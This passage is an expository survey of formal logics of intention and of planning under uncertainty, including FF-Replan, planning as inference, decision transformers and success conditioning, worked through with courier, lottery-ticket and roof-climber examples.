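An earlier logic by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque uses a different condition, called *realism*. Its worlds are complete histories rather than trees, and every history in which the agent gets what it wants must be one it believes possible. Anything the agent thinks inevitable is true in all of those histories, so it counts as a goal even if the agent doesn't want it. For example, a patient who wants a filling and believes that fillings always hurt would have pain as a goal.

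Rao and Georgeff avoid this by allowing some goal trees that match nothing the agent believes possible, such as one with painless dentistry. Because that tree contains no pain, pain isn't a goal. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* adds the converse requirement, that every goal tree come from a belief tree. That would rule out the painless tree and bring the problem back. The paper describes its conditions as very strong and refers to ways of relaxing them.

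A third condition, *weak realism*, requires only that the agent not believe its goals and intentions are unachievable. Fasli (2001) compares the three conditions in *Heterogeneous BDI Agents I* and gives each kind of agent a character.

| Condition | Must the agent believe that what it intends is achievable? | Must it intend side effects that it thinks inevitable? | Fasli's description |
|---|---|---|---|
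| Strong realism | Yes | No | Cautious |
| Realism | No | Yes | Enthusiastic |
| Weak realism | No | No | Balanced |

Fasli thinks the right condition depends on the job. A program that trades shares has to take risks and may need to adopt intentions without being sure it can carry them out, but a program that controls air traffic should not do this. In this comparison, weak realism fits best with Bratman's thesis that people may intend what they do not believe they will do, and it also avoids the dentist problem. *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* finds that, of the two older logics, Cohen and Levesque's captures some aspects of Bratman's thesis faithfully but leaves some side-effect problems unsolved, while Rao and Georgeff's solves those problems but captures only a weak form of the thesis.

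These conditions concern a single moment, but Rao and Georgeff also describe how long an agent keeps an intention. A *blindly committed* agent keeps it until it believes it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also drops the intention when it no longer believes success is possible, and an *open-minded* agent drops it when it no longer has the goal.

Rao and Georgeff add an axiom that no agent keeps an intention forever, to stop agents from procrastinating. From this they prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. The proof is less reassuring than it sounds, because the agent must drop the intention some day and may do so only when it believes it has succeeded. They admit that the result holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions.

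### Shoham's two databases

Yoav Shoham's *database perspective*, from *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009), is closer to how one might build such a program. A planner, whose inner workings don't matter, sends its results to two databases. One stores beliefs about what is true at various times, and the other stores intentions, each consisting of an action and a time. The databases must stay consistent with each other as the planner adds to them. Shoham later used these ideas in Timeful, a calendar application that Google bought in 2015.

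According to van Zee and Doder's *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions*, Shoham allows at most one intended action at a time, and no action may spoil the preconditions of the next one. The agent believes the postconditions of an intended action but only assumes its preconditions, meaning that it must not believe them false. Shoham thinks this matches what planners do: "Adopting an optimistic stance, they feel free to add intended actions".

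The courier does something similar when she decides in the morning to drive at four. She can start planning her evening in the town even if she has not thought about fuel yet. Settling that before looking for a restaurant would be tiresome. But if she learned that every filling station in the county was dry, she would have to give up the drive.

*Intention as Commitment toward Time* turns this into a formal logic by dividing beliefs into two kinds. *Strong beliefs* are about what is possible or inevitable, whatever the agent decides to do. *Weak beliefs* are what the agent gets by adding its intended actions to its strong beliefs and drawing all the consequences. If *SB* is the set of strong beliefs and *I* the set of intentions, then

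weak beliefs = everything that follows from *SB* together with "I do *a* at time *t*", for each (*a*, *t*) in *I*.

This logic leaves out actions with uncertain effects, so doing an action always brings about its postconditions. The courier might strongly believe that she can drive to the town at four and that she can stay at home. Once she intends to drive, she weakly believes that she will be in the town by evening. That belief follows directly from her intention, but the inference would be a mistake in a model that included breakdowns.

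The agent cannot infer the preconditions in the same way, because the logic makes them sufficient for an action to be possible, but not necessary. For example, it cannot infer from "I will drive" that there will be fuel. But under a separate *coherence condition*, the agent's strong beliefs must leave open at least one future in which the preconditions hold for the whole series of intended actions. Any actions may fill the gaps between the intended ones.

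It matters that the condition covers the whole series. An earlier formal version of Shoham's idea checked the preconditions of each action separately, and van Zee and Doder criticise it for accepting intentions that the agent cannot carry out together. In their example, a researcher in Luxembourg has enough money to attend a conference in New York or one in The Hague, but not both. Separate checks accept both intentions because the researcher can afford each trip on its own.

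### What an agent takes back

The division between strong and weak beliefs helps determine which beliefs to drop when a plan fails. Suppose the researcher chooses the conference in New York, weakly believes that she will therefore be there, and plans to visit a colleague in the city. Then the airline cancels her flight. She drops the conference, so she also drops the belief that she will be in New York and the visit that depended on it. She keeps her strong beliefs about what either trip would cost, because they did not depend on her going.

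The formal version revises strong beliefs first, regardless of the agent's intentions. This prevents wishful thinking, in which a robot would come to believe that it has enough money because it intends to go shopping. The agent then adopts any new intention that is coherent by itself, even if it has to drop all its old ones. If the new intention fits with all the old ones, the agent keeps them all. Otherwise it drops old intentions, but none that it could have kept.

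*Intention as Commitment toward Time* illustrates these rules with its household robot, Bobby, which has enough money for food or cleaning equipment but not both. Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cook at time 1. It then adopts the intention to buy cleaning equipment at time 1. Bobby has to drop the intention to cook because it can do only one thing at a time, and the intention to buy food because it can't afford both purchases. Its strong beliefs stay the same, but it stops believing that it will have food and starts believing that it will have cleaning equipment.

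The order in which an agent revises its intentions can affect which ones it keeps. In another of the paper's examples, an agent intends to go to the dentist and then out to eat. It learns that it won't be able to eat after the dentist, and it also decides to see a film at the time of the meal. If it takes in both changes together, it keeps the dentist visit and replaces the meal with the film. If it first takes in only that it can't eat after the dentist, it has to drop either the visit or the meal, and the rules let it drop the visit. The film then replaces the meal, so the agent keeps neither of its original intentions.

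### The robot and the bank

The paper's most striking example combines these rules with the permissive treatment of preconditions. Bobby intends to buy food at time 0, and its planner now adds the intention to buy cleaning equipment at time 2. Bobby still believes it doesn't have the money for both, and it has no plans for time 1.

To check coherence, the program asks whether there is some action *x* that would make this sequence possible:

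buy food at 0, do *x* at 1, buy equipment at 2.

Bobby's list of available actions includes robbing a bank, which would supply the money, while waiting or cooking would not. The two purchases are therefore coherent, and the rules require Bobby to keep both. In every future Bobby believes possible where it makes both purchases, it robs a bank at time 1. So "I will rob a bank at time 1" follows from its strong beliefs and its intentions, and becomes one of its weak beliefs.

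Bobby hasn't chosen to rob the bank, and the robbery isn't in its database of intentions. According to the paper, Bobby might also be unaware that the robbery follows. The program checked only whether there was some way to get the money, and even robbing a bank satisfied that check.

If Bobby had to believe that it would have the money before it could intend the second purchase, it would have turned the purchase down. But under this stricter rule, it also couldn't intend to cook dinner before knowing where the ingredients would come from, and much ordinary planning starts before the means are known. People often commit to a holiday before they have worked out how to pay for it. This is fairly safe because they would never consider most ways of getting the money, whereas Bobby's coherence check counts every action on its list.

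The paper's remedy is to give Bobby the strong belief that it will not rob a bank at any time, which rules out the robbery. The paper says that Bobby would then reject the equipment, but this doesn't seem to follow from the paper's rules, under which a new intention takes precedence whenever it is coherent by itself. Bobby can afford the equipment if it skips the food, so it should buy the equipment and drop the food.

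This is also a strange way to forbid an action, because Bobby can in fact rob a bank, and the remedy works by making it believe that no possible future contains a robbery. Evidence that robbery is possible could change that belief and bring the problem back. The paper acknowledges this and suggests leaving any action the agent should never perform off its list of actions. That would be safer, but it only works for bad actions that the designer has thought of, and a robot that can walk, lift and talk can probably combine harmless actions into a robbery.

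### Plans for actions that can fail

In Bobby's world the robbery would succeed, because every action does. Rao and Georgeff also use a bank robbery as an example, but they distinguish a thief who robs a bank, one who tries and fails, and one who never tries, because the consequences are quite different. In their logic, an agent that intends a basic action will attempt it, and the environment determines whether the attempt succeeds.

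When actions can have several outcomes, a fixed sequence may not be enough, and the plan has to specify what to do in each state that might arise. In 2003, Alessandro Cimatti and colleagues distinguished three standards for such plans. A *weak plan* reaches the goal on at least one possible run. A *strong plan* reaches the goal on every possible run. A *strong cyclic plan* may return to earlier states, but it never enters a state from which it could no longer reach the goal.

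Suppose the client's doorbell works only half the time. The courier's plan is weak if she intends to ring once and hand over the parcel. It is strong if she leaves the parcel with a porter who is always at the desk and always accepts parcels. It is strong cyclic if she rings until someone comes. If each ring has an independent 0.5 chance of working, she will have succeeded with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ after *n* rings, which is about 0.97 after five and 0.999 after ten.

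A strong cyclic plan still relies on an assumption, usually called *fairness*, that if an agent keeps repeating an action, each of its possible outcomes will eventually occur. This is reasonable if the bell has a loose contact but false if its wire is cut, and the courier may not know which is the case. Fairness also doesn't guarantee that she will succeed by six. If she arrives with time for only two rings, her chance is 0.75.

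Strong plans assume the least about luck, but they are guaranteed to work only if what happens is one of the outcomes the designer listed. The courier's model, for example, doesn't include the possibility that a porter faints. A plan for feeding a cat would have the same problem, because the exceptions Pollock describes are endless.

A classical planner ignores all outcomes except the intended one, so its plan is at best weak in a world where actions can fail. Such a planner seems a poor choice for an uncertain world, especially in a competition.

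### Planning on one outcome and replanning

*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that won the first international probabilistic planning competition, in 2004, by assuming success. The program rewrites the problem to remove chance and gives the result to FF, a fast classical planner. It follows FF's plan, without preparing for failures, until something unexpected happens. Then it makes a new plan from its current state using the same rewritten problem, so its expectations don't change after a failure.

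The program has two versions, which rewrite the problem differently. The one that won in 2004 keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. The later version turns every outcome into a separate action, so the courier's planner could choose between "ring and get an answer" and "ring and get no answer", and would choose the first. Yoon and colleagues guarantee only that each action this version picks starts some sequence with a non-zero chance of reaching the goal. It therefore follows a weak plan and looks for another when that one fails.

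In both the 2004 and 2006 competitions, a server simulated the environment. The planner sent an action, the server sent back the new state, and the planner had up to 30 attempts at each problem. Most of the 2004 entries calculated with the probabilities. The 2006 competition had 135 problems from nine areas. FF-Replan wasn't entered, but when Yoon and colleagues ran its later version on the same problems, it had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of the nine areas. Across all nine, it reached the goal in an average of 77 per cent of attempts, against 54 per cent for the winner.

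Part of the explanation is that FF-Replan is fast, because it only has to find one path from its current state. A problem with only 20 yes-or-no facts can have over a million states, and a planner that tries to find the best action for all of them may run out of time. In many of the problems, it was also easy to recover when an action went wrong. For example, a robot stacking blocks sometimes drops one on the table, but it can simply pick the block up again. FF-Replan still wasted effort on recoveries it hadn't prepared for. In its successful attempts at the 2006 block-stacking problems, it took 73 actions on average, while a planner that solved every problem took 37.

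The detailed results from 2004 show where the method fails. The table gives the number of successes in 30 attempts at five of the problems. Yoon and colleagues ran the any-outcome version after the competition.

| Problem | Can the planner recover from a failure? | FF-Replan, most likely outcome | FF-Replan, any outcome | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, with roadside assistance | Yes | 30 | 30 | 30 |
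| Driving, without it | Only with a spare tyre | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Air travel in steps that rarely work | Yes, by trying again | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi with risky double moves | Not always | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Blocks that may explode | Not always | 3 | 5 | 0 |

In both driving problems, the car may get a flat tyre on the way. In one, the driver can call for a new tyre and incur a penalty, and both versions of FF-Replan always arrived. In the other, the driver can't call for one and needs to take the route that has spare tyres along it. Nothing in FF-Replan's planning favours that route, because its plans don't include flat tyres. It arrived 7 times out of 30, while one of the other planners arrived every time.

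In the air travel problem, each step has only a small chance of working, so the traveller has to keep trying. The version that keeps only the most likely outcome treats every step as a failure, so it finds no plan and fails every time. The more optimistic version assumes that the next try will work, and keeps assuming this until one does. Planning on success therefore worked better in this problem than planning on the most likely outcome.

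Optimism shouldn't be blamed for every failure. In the exploding blocks problems, both versions of FF-Replan did badly, but all the planners that reasoned about the explosions did worse. Taking explosions into account is of little use if the planner can't work out how to avoid them in the time available.

Yoon and colleagues say that most of the competition problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. For instance, FF-Replan reached the goal in 82 per cent of its attempts at the 2006 tyre problems, but many of these problems needed no careful choice of route, and it seems to have been lucky on some of the others. The researchers do not conclude that probabilities are unnecessary, and they propose using a replanner to help design harder problems.

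### When a wrong step cannot be undone

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, ask which problems give a planner that reasons about probabilities a real advantage over one that replans. Their answer depends largely on whether the agent could avoid *dead ends*, states from which it can no longer reach the goal, by choosing differently. If there are no dead ends, a replanner can recover from its mistakes, though it may take longer than necessary. If a dead end is unavoidable, foresight won't remove the risk.

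Thiébaux and Little's *Climber*, written for the 2008 competition, gives a very small example. A man is stuck on a roof because his ladder has fallen. If he calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. He could also climb down without it, but he might fall and break his neck. In the competition version, the chance of a fall is 50 per cent. treszkai (2018) retells the problem with a 40 per cent chance, which is more interesting because a safe descent is then the most likely outcome.

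The man can climb down at once, which takes one action and succeeds with probability 0.6, or call for help and then use the ladder, which takes two actions and always succeeds. Both versions of FF-Replan treat the climb as safe, one because it ignores the less likely outcome, a fall, and the other because it lets the planner choose each action's outcome. If FF returns the shorter plan, the man climbs and dies with probability 0.4. Replanning can't help after a fatal fall because he must be alive to get down by either route.

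Now suppose that a slip leaves him back on the roof, unhurt. The probabilities are the same and the program makes the same choice, but now the choice is a good one. He will get down eventually, and he needs 1/0.6, or about 1.7, attempts on average, which is fewer than the two actions it takes to call for help and use the ladder. Whether assuming success leads to a good choice therefore depends on what happens after a failure, and the program discarded that information when it rewrote the problem.

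Small risks of this kind also build up, because the program never becomes more cautious. If he had to get down from three such roofs and climbed each time, his probability of surviving all three would be only about 0.22.

Yoon and colleagues discuss two ways to make FF-Replan more careful, one of which is *hindsight optimisation*. The program randomly decides in advance how each action would turn out, then finds a plan for that future. It repeats this many times and takes the action that most often came first in the plans. They expect this to be more robust when chance outcomes matter. On the roof, however, this rule would give the wrong answer. The climb would work in about 60 of every 100 random futures, and in each of those it would be the shortest way down. Calling for help would come first in only the other 40, so the program would choose the climb. Each plan is sensible for someone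 who knows what is going to happen, but the man doesn't know.

The other method is *policy rollout*. The program simulates each possible first action many times, lets FF-Replan choose the actions after that, and compares the average results. About 40% of the simulations of the climb end in a fatal fall, while calling for help always ends well. As long as the program counts a death as a very long plan, it will call for help. Yoon and colleagues tried a prototype on the 2006 exploding blocks problems and found that it significantly improved the results.

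However, rollout can reject a safe plan because its simulations include a later mistake that the program would not actually make. If the man is still on the ground, choosing between a job on the roof and a worse one indoors, the simulations of the roof job end with FF-Replan's reckless climb, so the program may reject that job as too dangerous. But once he was on the roof, the program would run new simulations and tell him to call for help.

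Some dead ends are unavoidable. If nobody is around to put the ladder back and the man can't stay where he is, the climb is his only option. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, note that unavoidable dead ends are common when actions may fail or resources are limited. No strong or strong cyclic plan exists in such cases, so they look for the highest probability of reaching the goal and a way of acting that achieves that probability. For the man on the roof, the highest probability is 0.6.

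FF-Replan would choose the climb too, so assuming success doesn't change his decision here. It would cause problems when he made further plans. To decide whether to pay extra for a refundable theatre ticket for that evening, he would need to compare the surcharge with a 0.4 chance of wasting a non-refundable one, as the courier did with her hotel room. FF-Replan can't make that comparison because it deletes the 0.4 before planning.

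## Choosing actions by supposing the goal is reached

An agent that conditions on success supposes that it has reached its goal, then takes the action that it would most probably have taken to get there. Unlike FF-Replan, this method keeps all the probabilities.

The courier can choose her route by supposing that she has arrived on time and working out which route she probably took. If she has no habit of favoring either route, each starts with a probability of 0.5. The probability that she takes the road and arrives on time is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. For the bridge it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Given that she has arrived on time, the probability that she came by road is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.3) = 0.6. She therefore takes the road, which is the right choice.

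A strong habit would mislead her. If she takes the bridge on four days out of five, the two figures become 0.18 and 0.48, and most of her punctual deliveries go over the bridge. Supposing success would then send her to the bridge, although the road is still the better route. Khardon and Sanner (2017), in *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference*, use Bayes' rule to relate the two questions:

P(plan | goal) = P(goal | plan) × P(plan) / P(goal).

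If every plan is equally probable at the start, the plan that is most probable given that the goal is reached is also the plan most likely to reach it. This result covers goals that the agent either reaches or misses, and plans that fix every action in advance.

### Turning rewards into probabilities

Agents often care about how well things go, and not only about whether they reach a goal. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes how to extend the method to rewards of any size, an approach that researchers call *planning as inference*. The designer first builds a probability model of the world's possible states, the agent's actions, and the chance of each next state after each action. The designer then adds a yes-or-no variable to every step, which means that the step was a success. Its probability depends on the reward *r* for that step:

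P(success) = exp(*r*).

The probability that a step succeeds is the exponential of its reward. No probability can exceed 1, so every reward must be zero or less, which the designer can ensure by subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them. The agent then supposes that every step succeeds and computes the probability of each action in its current state. Multiplying the success probabilities of several steps gives the exponential of their total reward, so supposing success gives much more weight to histories with a high total.

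Suppose an agent can choose one of two free lottery tickets. Ticket A pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 1 on average. Ticket B pays 5 for sure. Subtracting 10 from each payment gives the following figures.

| What happens | Reward | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket A wins | 0 | 1 |
| Ticket A loses | −10 | 0.000045 |
| Ticket B pays | −5 | 0.0067 |

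The agent's probability of success is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.000045, or about 0.10004, if it takes ticket A, and 0.0067 if it takes ticket B. Starting with equal weight on both tickets and supposing success, the agent prefers A by about 15 to 1. Given that it took A, supposing success also raises the probability that A won from 10 per cent to 0.1/0.10004, or 99.96 per cent.

In a longer task, the agent works backward from the last step. Write β(*s*, *a*) for the probability that the present step and all later ones are successes, if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The present step is a success with probability exp(*r*). The later steps depend on the next state, *s*′, so the agent averages over the states that might come next:

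β(*s*, *a*) = exp(*r*) × E[β(*s*′)].

E stands for that average, weighted by the real chances, and β(*s*′) is the probability of success from *s*′ onward. Levine takes logarithms, writing *Q* for log β(*s*, *a*) and *V* for log β(*s*′), and gets

*Q* = *r* + log E[exp *V*].

The standard formula for the value of an action, called a Bellman backup, is *Q* = *r* + E[*V*], the immediate reward plus the average value of what comes next. The formula from planning as inference takes exponentials of the values before averaging them, so one very good outcome can outweigh many bad ones.

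For ticket A, *V* is 0 after a win and −10 after a loss. The standard formula gives −9, while the planning-as-inference formula gives log 0.10004, or about −2.3. Adding back the 10 gives 7.7, so planning as inference values ticket A as highly as a guaranteed payment of 7.7. Levine calls such estimates optimistic and notes that they lead to risk-seeking behaviour.

The method takes some account of the odds, unlike the version of FF-Replan that can choose each action's outcome. If ticket A won only once in 1,000 draws, the agent would prefer B. But it prefers A whenever the chance of winning is above about 0.7 per cent, while an agent that compared average winnings would prefer A only if the chance were above 50 per cent.

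### Holding the world's chances fixed

The fault arises because success is evidence about luck as well as actions. If someone holding ticket A has succeeded, she almost certainly won the draw. The agent can choose the same ticket but cannot control the draw. Levine explains that the calculation in effect gives the agent some control over the probabilities of events in the world, with a penalty for moving them far from their true values.

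Levine's repair removes this control. The agent looks for the action probabilities that bring its possible histories closest to the successful ones, while keeping the true probabilities of the starting state and each next state. This kind of approximation is called *variational inference*. The calculation now produces the standard average, *Q* = *r* + E[*V*]. Ticket A scores −9 and ticket B scores −5, so the agent prefers B by a factor of exp(4), or about 55 to 1.

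Levine's repaired method would still take ticket A about 2 per cent of the time. It maximises reward plus *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the agent's choices are, so it keeps some randomness. The designer can reduce this randomness by making rewards count for more. If every reward counts double, the repaired method takes B almost 3,000 times as often as A. The same change makes the unrepaired method worse, so that it takes A about 2,200 times as often as B, up from 15 times.

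The two formulas agree when each action has only one possible result, because there is nothing to average and log(exp *V*) is just *V*. If ticket A always paid 1, an agent using plain conditioning would also prefer B by 55 to 1. Supposing success would not change the agent's beliefs about the payout, because the payout would already be certain.

The choice of exp(*r*) also matters. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, defines success so that its probability is proportional to the payment. With the tickets, a payment of 10 would always count as a success, a payment of 5 half the time, and a payment of 0 never. Ticket A then succeeds with probability 0.1 and ticket B with probability 0.5, so the agent prefers B by 5 to 1, the same ratio as their average payments.

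An agent that used Russo's definition and took the supposition literally would still be wrong about the draw, since ticket A can only succeed by winning, but it would choose the right ticket. Supposing success always distorts the forecast of a risky action, but whether it distorts the choice depends on what counts as success.

### Which kind of inference is planning

Planning as inference has another weakness, which concerns the agent's own later choices. Suppose the main road is closed, and the courier can take either the bridge or a lane that ends at a junction with ten turnings. Only one turning leads to the town, and she doesn't know which, but a sign at the junction shows the right one. If she takes the lane, she is sure to arrive, because she will read the sign.

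No fixed plan reflects this. If she has to name a turning before she leaves, she has a 0.1 chance of being right, so the bridge looks better at 0.6. Khardon and Sanner point out that the best plan must let each action depend on the state in which the agent takes it. Adding a separate action variable for every possible state would make the model far too large. The practical alternative, which standard decision-theoretic planners already use, is to alternate between choosing the best action at a step and averaging over its results.

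*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers had used the term "planning as inference" for several different calculations. The table applies the main ones to the courier's choice.

| Kind of inference | What it looks for | Lane | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | The single most probable successful history | 0.1 | 0.6 |
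| Marginal | The chance of success if later actions are random | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Marginal MAP | The best fixed sequence of actions, averaged over chance events | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Planning | The best rule for acting in each state, averaged over chance events | 1 | 0.6 |

She goes down the lane only if she uses the last calculation. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that all four calculations solve the same kind of optimisation problem and differ only in how they weight the entropy of states and actions. If the result of every action is certain, MAP, marginal MAP and planning give the same answer. If results are uncertain, marginal MAP approximates planning at least as well as the other common kinds of inference do, but it cannot represent an agent that reacts to what it sees.

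They tested this on 5,000 small random problems with an all-or-nothing reward at the end. When chance played a large part, their approximate version of planning inference chose better actions than even exact versions of the other methods. Exact MAP and marginal MAP did better when chance played little part. They also used six sets of problems from a 2011 planning competition. On the four that were nearly free of chance, the new method did about as well as the best older ones. On the other two, it did clearly better than the most sophisticated older method, which approximates marginal MAP.

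Planning inference does not fully cure the optimism about luck, however. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues score a plan by

(1/*λ*) log E[exp(*λR*)],

where *R* is the total reward and *λ* is a number that sets the agent's taste for risk. As *λ* approaches zero, the score approaches the average reward. At *λ* = 1, all four kinds of inference in the table choose ticket A. Planning inference chooses ticket B only if *λ* is below about 0.44. The courier's junction and the lottery tickets therefore call for separate corrections, one so that the agent can count on acting sensibly later and one so that it does not count on luck.

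Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) list this optimism as a known challenge in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, and test the entropy correction from Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. Their own method minimises *expected free energy*, a score that rises when a plan leads away from preferred outcomes or to ambiguous observations, and falls when the agent would learn something from the plan.

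In one test, an agent that could see only its own square and the eight around it had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It succeeded in 4 per cent of 100 attempts with plain conditioning, and in 89 per cent with either the correction or the full method. The difference may not measure optimism alone, since Nuijten and colleagues attribute the failures to poor coordination of the steps.

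Another test gave a different result. In a maze with unreliable moves, the agent could earn 1 by reaching the correct one of two goals, lose 1 at the wrong one, or take a safe exit worth 0.33. It could also accept a small penalty to find out which goal was correct. With plain conditioning, the agent took the safe exit in all 200 attempts. With the correction, it earned only 0.18 on average and never looked for the information. With the full method, which gives credit for learning, it looked every time and always earned 1. So supposing success does not always make an agent reckless, and correcting its view of the odds does not make it look for information it needs.

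### Asking a policy for a high return

An agent can also learn to act on a supposition without an explicit model of the world. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the decision transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. It uses the same kind of neural network as a language model, and learns from recordings of earlier behaviour to predict the next action, given the states, actions and returns so far. A *return* is the total reward from some point onward. A user then enters a high return, and the program takes the action it predicts would go with that return.

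Suppose the recordings show people taking the two tickets equally often. In every recording with a return of 10, the person took ticket A, so asking the program for 10 always gives ticket A, which earns 1 on average. Asking for 5 gives ticket B, which earns 5. More recordings would not help, because the program has correctly learned that a return of 10 comes from ticket A.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give a similar example with three actions that appear equally often in the data. One always returns 1. Another returns 1 half the time, but its average return is −2.5. A third of the recordings with a return of 1 contain this gamble, so a program asked for a return of 1 takes it a third of the time. The program's average return is (2/3) × 1 − (1/3) × 2.5, or about −0.17.

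They also prove when a program that has unlimited data and has learned the recorded probabilities exactly will reliably deliver the requested result. It will do so if and only if knowing the result would not change the probability of any chance event, given what the agent has done so far. A request for 10 fails this test because ticket A wins 10 per cent of the time in general but 100 per cent of the time in recordings with a return of 10. A request for 5 passes because ticket B always pays 5.

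Earlier tests had mostly missed the problem because they used games and simulated robots with little or no randomness. Paster and colleagues built new tests in which chance mattered, including a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048. The decision transformer won this game in about 60 per cent of attempts, even with the best choice of requested return. Training it on all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5 per cent of them made no difference. In the gambling example, its best average return was −0.02, although the safe action always gives 1.

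Their repair, ESPER, sorts recordings into groups so that knowing a recording's group does not help predict chance events. It then replaces each recording's label with the average return of its group. In the lottery, all the ticket A recordings would be grouped together and labeled 1, and all the ticket B recordings would be grouped together and labeled 5. A request for the highest available label would then select ticket B.

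ESPER always took the safe action in the gambling example. In the puzzle game 2048, it won about 80 per cent of its games, compared with 70 per cent for a conventional method that estimates the value of actions cautiously. Paster and colleagues warn that ESPER depends on learning a good model of how likely different outcomes are, and that its training can be unstable.

### Learning from successes in 2025 and 2026

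Decision transformers had attracted more than 2,000 citations by June 2025, according to *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), whose title suggests that doubt had also grown. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) that asking for a return leads to the best policy only if the world is nearly free of chance, the recordings include expert behaviour, and each return corresponds to a single best action.

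The simpler practice of copying successful attempts is now common. A developer lets a program make many attempts, discards the failures, and trains it to imitate the rest. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) lists uses in language models and in robots that practise on their own. Russo notes that a language model's steps involve no outside chance, since each new word or word fragment is just added to the text. This removes one source of misleading luck, although a lucky guess can still reach the right answer.

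Russo proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the probability of success. For example, if the courier picks a route at random, she arrives on time with probability 0.75. If she then copies the mix of routes in her successful trips, she takes the road 60 per cent of the time and arrives on time with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. She would do better still by always taking the road, which gives a probability of 0.9.

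The improvement can be tiny. In one of Russo's examples, two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and a program starts by choosing each one half the time. Copying its successes raises its success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1 per cent of the possible gain. Almost half of the successes came from the worse action, so copying them hardly changes what the program does.

Repeating the conditioning helps. Brun and Sun prove that, under fairly general conditions, it converges to the best policy that uses only actions the agent already sometimes takes. After ten rounds, the courier would favour the road by 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1. If she had never taken the road, however, she would have no successful road trips to copy, so repetition would never lead her to try it.

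These guarantees also depend on what counts as success. Developers often count an attempt as a success if its return exceeds some threshold. In the ticket example, any threshold between 5 and 10 makes ticket A the only way to succeed. An agent that started by choosing at random would go from earning 3 on average to always choosing ticket A and earning 1 on average. Under Russo's proportional definition, it would choose ticket B five times out of six and earn about 4.3 on average.

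A high threshold is sometimes useful. Russo simulates 100 options, of which one reliably returns about 0.9 and the rest average 0.5 but often return close to 0 or 1. A moderately high threshold picks out the reliable option better than the proportional definition does. A very high threshold favours the erratic options, because they sometimes return nearly 1. Developers who use thresholds therefore need to know how much the returns in their data depend on chance.

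Some recent robot models are conditioned on a yes-or-no label instead of a return. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes one that takes in camera images and instructions and produces movements. Its label marks whether an action has an *advantage*, meaning that it leads to better results than the robot's usual behaviour in that situation. As *ExToken* (2026) summarises the training method, the developers first train a *value function*, which estimates how well things will go from each situation, and use it to estimate the advantage of each recorded action. They then train the model to produce actions with and without the label, and can repeat the process as the robot gains experience.

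Someone choosing tickets at random earns 3 on average, so ticket A has an advantage of −2 and ticket B an advantage of +2. Requesting an action with a positive advantage would select ticket B. This works only if the advantage estimates average over good and bad luck. If the developers labelled each recording by the result of its own draw, choosing ticket A would count as a good action whenever it won, and the original problem would return.

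### Whether goals should be stored as predictions

If an agent can choose actions by supposing that it has reached its goal, perhaps it could store the goal as a prediction. *Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, proposes something like this. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) describes preferred outcomes as prior beliefs, which shape how the agent plans. Roughly speaking, a person expects to be warm, finds that she is cold, and puts on a coat to make her observations match the expectation.

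Friston and colleagues distinguish agents that only consider the consequences of their actions from agents that also aim at a particular end state. To model the second kind, they work backward from the intended end state and penalise moves that lead to dead ends. In simulations of a maze and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, this method allowed an agent to reach distant goals while looking only a few steps ahead. The method is closer to ordinary backward planning than to conditioning on success.

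Storing preferences as probabilities need not make an agent optimistic about luck. One part of expected free energy, which active inference researchers call *risk*, measures how far the agent's forecast of an action's outcomes differs from its preferences. Suppose those preferences give each outcome a probability proportional to exp(*r*). For ticket A, the agent compares them with a forecast that still includes a 90 per cent chance of losing. If it chose by risk alone, it would favour ticket B by about 39 to 1. The agent stays realistic because it keeps its forecast separate from its preferences, though both are probabilities.

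In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Richard Ngo describes a related idea, the *goal-model*, which is like a model of the world but represents how the agent wants the world to be. He contrasts this with a *utility function*, which gives every possible world a score. An architect may have a detailed sense of how the parts of an ideal cathedral fit together, yet be unable to say how much worse some other cathedral would be. She can still work toward the ideal by correcting departures from it, without scoring every alternative.

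Ngo calls the idea inchoate, and one of his examples shows a limit to it. A school student who wants to run a large company is too far from that goal to steer toward it directly, so she first has to choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed. She can't work out those odds, or how much a lesser career is worth, by picturing herself as chief executive. She needs to know both to decide whether to take a risk, just as the agent does when it chooses between the tickets.

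A comment on *On Goal-Models* offers the decision transformer as a simple working example, since it acts on a goal without a utility function. The comment also notes that the transformer cannot always report how likely it is to reach the goal, does not reliably choose the action most likely to reach it, and can mistake correlation for causation. Its choice also depends on what it predicts about its own later actions, which may be poor, as at the courier's junction.

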